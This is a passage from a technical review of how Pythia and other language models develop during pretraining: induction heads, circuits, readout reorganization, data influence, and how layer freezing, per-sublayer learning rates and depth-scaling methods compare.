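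Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly and very early in training, whatever the model's size, as long as it has at least two layers. Later papers give different ranges for their result. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives 2 to 5 billion tokens, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives 1 to 3 billion.

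Aoyama and colleagues tested what sets the date. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens in each sequence), and gave every checkpoint a random sequence of tokens repeated twice. An induction head should attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The average strength of this attention is the head's score, and the heads emerge when the score begins its steep rise. The number of training steps this takes is approximately

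U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length. Predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size was the only one of the three predictors without a significant effect, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A small effect of size could still have gone undetected, since most configurations had only one run.

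The formula gives these dates for Pythia's context length of 2,048 tokens:

| Sequences per batch | Predicted step | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 390 | 0.82 billion |
| 256 | 650 | 0.34 billion |
| 64 | 1,090 | 0.14 billion |

With smaller batches, induction heads form after more training steps but fewer tokens. They may form at around the same point in all Pythia models because those models share a batch size and context length. If a model family used smaller batches for its smaller models, induction heads would form at different times across sizes even if size itself had no effect.

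### Circuits in Pythia

A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a task almost as well as the whole. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every public checkpoint. They used four simple tasks. In one, the model reads that Anna and Tom went to a shop and that Tom gave a book to someone, and should predict "Anna". The others test whether the model completes a date range with a later year, chooses a pronoun of the expected gender, and makes a verb agree with its subject.

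To find a circuit, they scored each connection between heads and MLPs by estimating how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried the signal from an altered prompt instead of the original one. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Induction heads appeared in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. This is later than the formula predicts, perhaps because the formula estimates when the rise starts, while Tigges and colleagues measured the combined strength of all such heads in a circuit. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the shop example, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or steps 1,000 to 3,800. The models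 got better at the tasks as these heads formed or just afterwards.

Learning speed did not rise steadily with model size. Extra size made little difference beyond 70 million parameters on the pronoun task and 160 million on the dates task. On the names task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. Tigges and colleagues also tracked the performance of the 6.9B and 12B models, which learned at a pace closer to that of the 160M model. These two models had the lowest peak learning rates, which could have slowed them down.

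These timings agree with the seed comparison by Fehlauer and colleagues, in which the phases of agreement began at about the same steps at five sizes. They also make it unlikely that larger models settled earlier because they acquired their functions sooner, since the heads should then have formed sooner too. All the heads formed before step 4,000, yet around step 28,600, a fifth of the way through training, the layers of small models were still much further from their final state than those of larger models. The difference must come from other functions or from how much the layers change after these heads have formed.

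Tigges and colleagues found some evidence that circuits keep changing. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, but even these sometimes shifted late in training. When different heads took over parts of a task, the model usually still solved it the same way. Successor heads eventually weakened without any loss of performance. A layer's activations can therefore change while the circuit running through it still does the same job.

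The tasks were easy enough that almost all the models reached the same final performance, though the 70M model was the main exception. Functions that only large models can learn have no formation time in small models, so this comparison cannot show whether harder functions also form at the same time across model sizes.

### The readout reorganizes early

Most of these dates depend on the model's outputs, and therefore on its readout, which is itself still learning. The score of a token is the dot product h · w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

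Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A rise in accuracy can come from the hidden state (the first term), the readout (the second) or both together (the third).

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the readout in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They described the rows of all tokens at 32 checkpoints with one shared set of directions, called features. Each row at each checkpoint combines a small fraction of these features, and a feature's direction and strength can change during training. They used six measures of how much the features change between neighboring checkpoints and looked for the period in which all six were high together, compared with a baseline in which they shifted each measure in time independently.

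The window was the same in all three models, from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of training. The evidence is weakest for the largest model. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis on random samples of features, they found the same window in 222 of 400 trials for the 6.9B model, compared with 370 for the 160M model. In OLMo-2-7B, from another model family, the strongest change came 1–3% of the way through the first stage of training, but it did not stand out clearly from the baseline.

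The match between sizes is also coarse because the checkpoints in this period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A window could start only at a checkpoint, so a difference of a few hundred steps would not show up. Two other measurements suggest that the readout may develop slightly later in larger models. Its ten strongest directions moved most in the interval ending at step 256 in the 160M and 1B models, but in the interval ending at step 512 in the 6.9B model. He and colleagues also tested when a simple classifier could tell from a token's row whether the word belonged to a category such as animals or foods. For the typical category, the classifier first succeeded at step 256 in the 160M model and at step 512 in the 1B model.

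### Swapping readouts

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability, perhaps because the noun just before the verb is singular. When He et al. kept the hidden state from step 1,000 but replaced the readout with the one from the final checkpoint, the prediction changed to "are".

An invented example with a two-number hidden state shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) when the subject is plural and (1, −2) when it is singular. The model predicts "are" over "is" when the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the two words' output rows ("are" minus "is") is positive. If this difference is (−1, 0.3) at first, the plural subject gives −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and the singular one gives −1.6. Both are negative, so the model always predicts "is" and is right half the time.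 If the difference later becomes (−0.2, 0.6), the same hidden states give 1.0 and −1.4, and both predictions are correct. A probe trained on the hidden states could have used the second number to tell plural from singular from the start.

Over 320 prompts of this kind, accuracy on the hidden states from step 1,000 was 0.800 with the readout from that step and 0.925 with the final one. He and colleagues then rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible before swapping it in. Rotation preserves the relative arrangement of the tokens' rows, so the final readout should have kept its advantage if that arrangement were the cause. Instead, accuracy fell to 0.566, close to chance. The gain therefore depends on the exact directions of the final rows, and the swap alone is weak evidence that the early hidden state already held the answer.

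Probes give better evidence, because they do not use any readout. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of prompt.

| Model | Probe at step 0 | Probe at step 512 | Model's own choice at step 512 | Model's own choice at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At both sizes, the hidden states separated singular from plural subjects by step 512, when the models were still choosing at random. Applying readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to these states did no better. The models' own choices had improved by step 1,000, so the delay between separating the subjects and choosing better may be anywhere from a few steps to several hundred.

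Not every task shows this delay. For pronouns such as "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own choices improved together. On the task with two names, a probe scored about 0.92 in the 6.9B model before any training, so the probe's early lead on that task is not a sign of learning. Some gaps remained at the end of training. In sentences like "The author that admires the senators", a probe could identify perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the 6.9B model chose the right verb only 75% of the time.

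The readout also lagged in ordinary next-token prediction. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (natural-log units). This gain did not depend on the readout's orientation. But the test text covered nine languages, and only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English. On English alone, the best readout lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, and the one from step 1,000 raised it by 0.73 nats. Pythia's training text is mostly English, so the lag seems small on the kind of text the model mainly learned from.

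### Changing the readout's learning rate

To test whether the readout's learning rate affects these dates, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens. The runs had the same initial weights and data order, and three differed only in that rate.

| Readout's learning rate | Step at which a typical feature is strongest | Step by which outputs catch up with the probe | Final loss |
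|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times | 32 | 1,024 | 3.37 |

The probe in this experiment predicted how common the next token was, a much simpler property than grammar. A faster readout developed earlier, and at step 128 the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal run's, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training. Halving the learning rate warm-up in a fourth run did not change when the features peaked, so the warm-up probably does not explain why the readout reorganizes at this point in Pythia.

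The step at which a model appears to learn something, judged by its outputs, can therefore differ between sizes even if the layers below learn it at the same step. Pythia's peak learning rate is five times as high in the 160M model as in the 6.9B model. In the small runs, each fourfold increase in learning rate halved the step at which a typical feature was strongest, so the lower learning rate alone could delay the 6.9B model's readout by a factor of about two. The strongest directions of the readout did move about that much later. If larger models learn something sooner in their hidden states, a slower readout could hide it.

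That estimate is speculative, because width also affects how much one update changes a score. Each condition was run only once, and the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in the 31M model, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Training a larger model with several readout learning rates would show whether the effect also occurs at that size.

### Later transitions in smaller models

Size differences are clearer when researchers ask which training texts move the model towards its final weights. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define the contribution of an update as the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to those weights:

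contribution = 2Δ · (θ\* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

Here θ is the current weights, θ\* is the final weights, and Δ is the update. Suppose a model has two weights that are now (0, 0) and will end at (3, 4). The squared distance to the final weights is 25. An update of (1, 0) reduces it to 20 and so contributes 5, while an update of (0, −1) raises it to 34 and so contributes −9.

Nishida and colleagues estimated the contributions of individual training sequences in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, the contribution of hard-to-predict text relative to easier text peaked in the middle of training. This pattern was weaker in the 12B model. In the 70M and 160M models, the shift towards difficult text came only near the end of training.

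Scientific and technical text followed a similar course. In models with at least 410 million parameters, it was common among the lowest contributors earlier in training and less common later. In the two smallest models, its share among the lowest contributors was still rising when training ended. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. The contrast between the 160M and 410M models also appeared in *PolyPythias* runs with other seeds, except for one 410M run in which training failed, so it is unlikely to be a result of the particular seed used.

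Another possible explanation is the choice of endpoint. For the 1.4B model, Nishida and colleagues recalculated the contributions using earlier checkpoints instead of the final weights. The ranking of texts barely changed with step 140,000 as the endpoint (a rank correlation of 0.997), but was partly reversed with step 30,000 (−0.55). Whether a text counts as influential or harmful can therefore depend on the endpoint.

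Small Pythia models have higher learning rates than large ones, so training may replace their weights faster. A small model's final weights would then mostly reflect recent updates, and a late shift in influence could result from its learning rate rather than from slow progress through phases. Repeating the analysis on two sizes with the same peak learning rate, such as the 6.9B and 12B models, would remove the difference in learning rate.

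The estimate, which treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent and uses only the saved checkpoints, is also least accurate early in training. In the 70M model, its correlation with the exact contribution was 0.62 around step 1,000, 0.81 around step 10,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000.

### How much of a layer the predictions need

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an MLP's output a model needs for its predictions. At several checkpoints, they split the output into components and learned a mask that could turn each one down or off. The mask had to keep as little of the output as possible while leaving the model's predictions nearly unchanged. They then replaced the original output with the masked one and ran the model.

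A typical mask retained 46.6% of the components in Pythia-70M, 22.9% in the 160M model and 10.1% in the 410M model. The number retained also fell, from about 120 to 88 to 52, even though the wider models started with more components. Larger models may perform the same function with fewer components, or they may just depend less on any one MLP. The 70M model has six layers and the 410M model has 24, so damage to a single MLP should matter less in the larger one.

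The masks discarded much of the activations' variation. In the 410M model, the masked output was hardly closer to the original than a constant average would have been, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. A layer's CKA score mostly reflects high-variance directions, so it may be a poor measure of the part of the layer's output that affects predictions.

Bernas and colleagues found that masking changed the predictions more at later checkpoints in all three Pythia models. This effect showed almost no trend from early to late layers, whereas activations settle in the early layers first. Despite its title, the study does not date when a concept first becomes sufficient, as they acknowledge. Its first checkpoint for the 410M model is step 10,000, long after induction heads have formed.

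The advantage of larger models did not extend fully to EuroBERT, a family of models that fill in missing words. Masking changed Pythia-410M's predictions less than Pythia-70M's in 93% of matched comparisons, but it changed the predictions of the larger of two EuroBERT models less in only 21%.

### Choosing checkpoints

Studies of how induction heads or the readout form need checkpoints from roughly the first 4,000 steps of Pythia. The public checkpoints are too sparse to show the order in which different model sizes develop them. Other model families may have even fewer early checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues excluded the original OLMo models because the first checkpoint after initialization came at 4 billion tokens, probably after the heads had formed. Rerunning only the first 2,000 steps of several Pythia sizes and saving the weights every 20 steps would show whether larger models develop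 induction heads and the readout slightly earlier or later. Each rerun would take about 1.4% of the compute of a full training run.

After that period, the best checkpoint to use depends on model size. By a fifth of the way through training, Pythia-2.8B's activations are a reasonable first guide to the broad arrangement of its final ones. This isn't true of the 160M model, especially in its later layers, so conclusions about its final state need checkpoints from near the end of training.

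Researchers should also compare any checkpoint with its neighbors. He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 with readouts from later steps. The loss was 2.50 with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The fault is in the released readout from step 116,000, and a study that used only that checkpoint could mistake the fault for a stage of training.

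### Reusing probes and learned features

Because CKA ignores rotation, a probe trained on an early checkpoint may not work on a later one, even if the layer settled early. Suppose a layer represents plural subjects as (1, 0) and singular ones as (−1, 0) at an early checkpoint, but as (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the final one. A probe that uses the first number would be useless at the final checkpoint. A researcher can test for this by applying the old probe directly, then again after fitting a rotation between the two checkpoints on unlabeled text. If the probe works only after the rotation, the information is still there but in a different direction.

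The same problem affects the logit lens, which applies the readout to a model's intermediate hidden states to see which token they favor. Using the final checkpoint's readout on early checkpoints can be misleading, as the drop from 0.925 to 0.566 shows. From about step 1,000 onward, Pythia-1B's hidden states worked best with the readout from their own checkpoint or the next one, so using one of those is safer.

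Features learned from a single checkpoint may not carry over to other checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, features fitted only to the final readout described it well but failed on early checkpoints. Fitting features to many checkpoints at once avoids this problem, but the results then depend on which checkpoints are included. About 24% of the features in Pythia-1B's readout peaked early and decayed when the fit included the start of training, but only 0.02% did when the fit began at step 256.

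Bernas and colleagues tested whether components from earlier checkpoints could replace those of the final model, after training a linear map between them. The typical drop in accuracy was 5.4 percentage points in Pythia-70M, 4.7 in the 160M model and 0.9 in the 410M model. This fits with larger models settling earlier, but it is weak evidence that the features lasted. Even in the 410M model, the transferred components reproduced the final activations barely better than the average activation would, so accuracy may again have dropped little because the model does not depend much on any one MLP. OLMo-1B lost 2.7 points, more than the smaller Pythia-410M.

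### When a small model can stand in

For simple functions that form early, a small Pythia model can show how a large one solves a task and roughly when it learns to. The 160M model is a safer choice than the 70M one, which performed worst in the circuit study and, late in training, lost some of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The comparison should use models trained with the same batch size and context length, because these affect when induction heads form.

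A small model is less useful for predicting which components a large one will use. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits, and Trott found previous-token heads in different layers even among models of the same size. A researcher can carry over the type of head and the order of the steps from the small model, then search for the heads again in the larger one.

Small Pythia models are least representative of large ones late in training. The 70M and 160M models differ from those with at least 410 million parameters in when the influence of different texts changes, and their loss eventually rises. The 410M model is a better substitute in the influence study, but its loss also rises late in training. Matched training settings may make smaller substitutes more reliable, since sufficiently wide networks trained under muP develop similar features at the same steps. In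 work on Pythia, a late-training finding needs to be checked on at least one model with 1.4 billion parameters or more before it is applied to large models.

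## What layer differences mean for training methods

If most layers of a large model are close to their final state after a fifth of training, a developer could stop updating them to save compute. This technique, called layer freezing, works well in fine-tuning, but the few results from language-model pretraining are less encouraging. Two other methods look more promising, and neither depends on the order in which layers settle. One gives each kind of sublayer its own learning rate, and the other rescales the layers of deep models so that all of them keep learning.

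### What freezing saves

For each weight matrix, a training step does three multiplications that take about the same amount of compute. The forward pass computes the matrix's output. The backward pass computes the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the matrix's input, which the layers below need. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

Suppose a developer freezes the embedding table and the bottom half of the layers after 20% of training. The frozen layers then need no backward pass, because nothing below them is still being trained. This saves 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.8 ≈ 27% of the compute spent on layers. Freezing the top half instead would save only 13%, since the gradient still has to pass through those layers to reach the bottom half.

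The total saving depends on model size because the readout keeps training. In Pythia-70M, the readout has about 26 million weights, more than all six layers together, so the total saving would be about 11%. In the 2.8B model, the readout is about 5% of the matrix weights, so the saving would be 25%.

Frozen layers still have to run forward on every batch. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) proposes storing their outputs and reusing them when the same data appears again. But most pretraining text appears only once or twice, so most stored outputs would be reused at most once. They would also take up about 5 terabytes per billion tokens, at a width of 2,560 and two bytes per number.

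Freezing can also reduce training time by less than it reduces compute. *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025) describes how, when layers are split among several processors, those with frozen layers finish early and wait for the others. In *TimelyFreeze* (2026), Cho, Han and colleagues use the timing of the whole schedule to choose how much to freeze on each processor. They report up to 40% higher throughput on LLaMA-8B with comparable accuracy.

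### From image classifiers to transformers

Raghu and colleagues proposed freezing layers from the bottom up after observing that order with SVCCA. FreezeOut, another early method, lowers each layer's learning rate to zero on a fixed schedule. *Local Masking Meets Progressive Freezing* (2023) gives the learning rate of layer i at step t as

αᵢ(t) = 0.5 × αᵢ(0) × (1 + cos(πt / tᵢ))

where tᵢ is the step at which the layer freezes. If tᵢ is 40,000, the layer trains at half its initial rate at step 20,000 and stops at step 40,000, whether or not it has finished learning. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Egeria*, FreezeOut lost a lot of accuracy on many models.

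*AutoFreeze* (2021) uses gradients monitored during training to determine when to freeze layers. It made fine-tuning BERT up to 2.55 times as fast on one GPU without affecting accuracy. Fine-tuning is an easier case than pretraining because the layers have already learned general features.

Egeria extends adaptive freezing to training from scratch. It runs the same data through the model and a low-precision copy from earlier in the run, then compares their activations at the lowest layer still training. Once the difference stops changing, Egeria freezes that layer and moves up to the next. It also updates the copy from time to time, and unfreezes every layer if the learning rate falls by 90%.

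Freezing layers sped up training by 19% to 43% at the same target accuracy. The largest gain was in a translation transformer with 12 layers, and the smallest was in one with four. This is consistent with larger models having more layers to freeze, but the two models ran on different hardware and had different accuracy targets.

In ResNet-56, an image classifier trained for 200 epochs, freezing blocks of layers too early, at epoch 20 or 50, lowered accuracy by up to nearly 2%. Some layers looked stable for dozens of epochs, then changed again when the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. A layer can therefore be stable at one learning rate and still change at a lower one. Pythia's learning rate falls continuously, so a layer that seems stable early in the run may still change later.

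### Freezing during language-model pretraining

*Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) compares two normalization designs in a model that grows during pretraining. The model trains for 150,000 steps, gaining a new block of layers at step 50,000 and another at step 100,000. In one version the earlier blocks keep training, and in the other they are frozen.

The published differences between the two designs imply that freezing raised the loss by roughly 0.15 nats. The designs differed by about 0.033 in loss both with and without freezing, but by 0.51 in perplexity without freezing and 0.60 with it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same difference in loss produces a larger difference in perplexity when perplexity is higher. The figures therefore imply a perplexity of about 15 without freezing and 18 with it.

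If the blocks were equally deep, freezing saved a third of the layer compute. Stopping normal training earlier would also save compute. Suppose that limited data accounts for 0.25 nats of the loss, and that this part falls as the number of tokens to the power of −0.3. Training on a third less text would then raise the loss by only about 0.03 nats. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between this increase and the one from freezing is large enough to make freezing look like the worse choice here. However, the layers were frozen before they had settled, and each frozen block had trained without the layers above it. Freezing settled layers in a complete model could raise the loss less.

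Freezing can also protect trained layers from untrained ones. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adds layers as the training text gets harder, and briefly freezes the old layers each time. The final model had a perplexity of 24.50 on text from the early stages, compared with 30.84 without the freezing phase and 26.96 for an ordinary model. Skipping the freeze improved some benchmark scores but lowered the average. *LESA* (2025) adds layers to an already pretrained model, and the model's loss converged faster when only the new layers trained.

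Freezing the early layers may be a mistake in continued pretraining, where a finished model trains on new text. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026), which introduces a tool for deciding which layers to train, recommends freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones, the reverse of bottom-up freezing. Layers that converge first on one kind of data may still need to change when the model trains on another.

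### Why a CKA of 0.8 is not enough

After a fifth of training, the MLP activations in Pythia-2.8B had an average CKA of 0.8 with their final state. This is weak evidence that the MLP layers can be frozen at that point, because CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, and predictions may depend on lower-variance ones that are still changing.

A developer also can't compute this score during the run, because it requires the last checkpoint. Egeria avoids that problem by comparing with an earlier copy, but this can only show that a layer has stopped changing for now.

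A low score doesn't rule out freezing either. In run B of the toy model introduced at the start, the hidden unit had a CKA of 0 with its final state at the first checkpoint, but the training loss was already zero, so freezing the unit there would not have increased it. In a real model, later layers could compensate for some of what a frozen layer failed to learn. The settling curves don't show whether this happens, because every layer in those runs kept training.

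Nobody appears to have measured how freezing layers based on when they settle affects the final loss in language models of different sizes. One could continue training Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B from a fifth of the way through, with and without freezing the bottom half of the layers. If early settling makes layers safe to freeze, freezing should raise the loss less in the 2.8B model than in the 160M model. Comparing each frozen run with a shorter unfrozen run that uses the same total compute would show whether freezing is the better use of that compute.

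### Learning rates for different sublayers

A developer can train parts of the model at different speeds instead of stopping some layers. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) bases this on sharpness, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Large steps overshoot in sharp directions, so the sharpest parts of a model can limit the learning rate for the whole model.

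The study estimates the average sharpness of a group of n weights as B × ‖g‖² / n, where B is the batch size and g is the gradient computed with labels taken from the model's own predictions. The embedding table was by far the flattest part, followed by the query and key matrices, the MLPs, and then the value and output matrices. The normalization parameters were much sharper than everything else. This order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and lasted for the rest of training.

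This is partly because a transformer multiplies its parts together. As in the earlier network with two weights, the multiplication makes the loss more sensitive to parts with smaller weights.

The resulting method, Blockwise LR, keeps the usual learning rate for normalization and multiplies it by 10 for the embedding, 8 for queries and keys, 6 for MLPs, and 4 for values and outputs. The table shows the final loss of a 0.25-billion-parameter LLaMA model under several variants.

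| Parts with a higher learning rate | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.834 |
| Embedding | 2.818 |
| Embedding and MLP | 2.791 |
| Embedding, MLP and attention | 2.784 |
| Normalization only (doubled) | 2.837 |

Model size made little difference to the benefit. Ordinary AdamW needed nearly twice as many steps to reach the same loss at sizes from 0.12 to 1.1 billion parameters, and 1.92 times as many at the largest. The learning-rate multipliers were tuned on one small model and worked at every size. They may not need to differ from one another, since all of them are well above 1. A run that multiplied every learning rate except normalization's by 6 would show how much the differences among the other multipliers help.

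In the study's eight-layer model, sharpness differed between kinds of sublayer but showed no clear trend from early to late layers. This result does not support setting learning rates by depth. It also weakens the case that early layers settle first because their minima are flatter, at least for language models of this kind.

Blockwise LR could even make layers settle later. The 1.1B model's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and weight decay of 0.1 give an AdamW timescale of 25,000 steps. If weight decay scales with the learning rate, as it usually does in AdamW, Blockwise LR shortens the MLPs' timescale to about 4,200 steps. Training would then replace old weights much faster. The layers might resemble their final state later even though the loss falls sooner, so early settling is not a goal in itself.

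### Late layers that contribute little

The late layers of a large model could also settle early because each adds little relative to the residual stream. Most current language models, including Pythia, use pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream, so the stream grows as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) illustrates this with independent layer outputs of length 1. After L layers, the stream has a length of about √L, so the next layer's output is half as long as the stream when L is 4 and an eighth as long when L is 64.

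*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes deep pre-norm layers pass the stream on almost unchanged. The researchers removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models. Removing a late layer often barely affected scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and larger models had more layers that could be removed without a significant loss. BERT-Large, which normalizes the stream after each addition (post-norm), showed the opposite pattern, as did a post-norm LLaMA model with 130 million parameters when compared with an otherwise identical pre-norm version.

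Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where layers switch from mainly erasing parts of the residual stream to strengthening what is already there. In Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the switch came 58% to 69% of the way up on one benchmark. The number of layers above it rose from 11 in the two smaller models to 20 in the two larger ones. These later layers still affect the predictions. When Hu and colleagues applied the readout to intermediate layers, the top five tokens did not overlap substantially with the final top five until 86% to 97% of the way up.

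Redundant layers can be useful together even if each is expendable. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. Under this scaling, removing one of 32 layers would raise that part of the loss by only about 3%, but removing half of them would double it.

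CKA ignores the size of a layer's output, so Pythia's settling scores can't distinguish a late layer that learned quickly from one that does little. Removing each layer of Pythia-2.8B in turn and comparing how much performance drops with that layer's settling curve would help tell them apart. If the late layers that settled early were also the ones whose removal hurt performance least, underuse would be part of the reason larger models appear to converge sooner.

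### Keeping deep layers useful

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l to slow the growth of the stream. In a 130M model, this cut the variance at the last layer from about 175 to 25. The gain in loss was larger in bigger models:

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity, LayerNorm Scaling | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
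| 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.04 |
| 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.07 |
| 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.07 |
| 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.08 |

A 7B model improved from 2.69 to 2.50, but it trained on only 20 billion tokens, or about 3 per parameter. The comparisons in the table also used the same learning rate for every method, so pre-norm might have done better with a rate tuned for it.

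Newer tests of LayerNorm Scaling are less favorable. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not make 360M and 1.7B models use their later layers more, but adding layers gradually during training did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tuned the learning rate for each method at every depth, up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream, had the lowest loss at every depth.

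Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extend muP to depth with a set of rules they call CompleteP. The central change is to scale down what each sublayer adds to the stream as the number of layers L grows:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) × F(hₗ)

CompleteP uses α = 1, and an earlier proposal uses α = 0.5. The choice affects whether layers become lazy. Suppose F multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and training changes w₁ by a and w₂ by b. The product then changes by w₂a + w₁b + ab. In a lazy layer, ab is negligible, so the layer learns as if it were linear in its weights.

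Each layer's contribution must shrink as 1/L for the stream as a whole to change at the same pace at any network depth. With α = 0.5, this requires weight changes proportional to 1/√L. The term ab then shrinks relative to the other terms, to half its one-layer share at 4 layers and a tenth at 100. With α = 1, the scaling factor already shrinks each contribution as 1/L, so the weight changes don't need to shrink and ab keeps its share.

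Learning rates tuned on a two-layer model also worked for models with up to 128 layers under CompleteP, but not under muP alone. Dey and colleagues compared CompleteP and muP in models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Shape | Loss, muP | Loss, CompleteP | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

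Depth matters more than parameter count here, since both models are about the same size. The 32-layer model is closer in shape to Pythia-2.8B, so the smaller saving is the better estimate for models with that shape. Dey and colleagues attribute the larger saving to muP's learning rate being further from its best value in deep models, so retuning muP at each depth would recover some of that saving. Bergsma and colleagues used CompleteP for the Celerity models, which have 13 to 40 layers, after finding it more efficient and reliable than muP.

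*Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the bottom-up order by holding back deeper layers at the start of training, rather than freezing early layers late in training. Each layer's contribution to the residual stream rises gradually to full strength, and deeper layers take longer. In a 7B model with 32 layers, the last layer reached full strength at step 32,000. The loss was higher than ordinary pre-norm's at first but later fell below it, and the gap kept widening after all layers had reached full strength.
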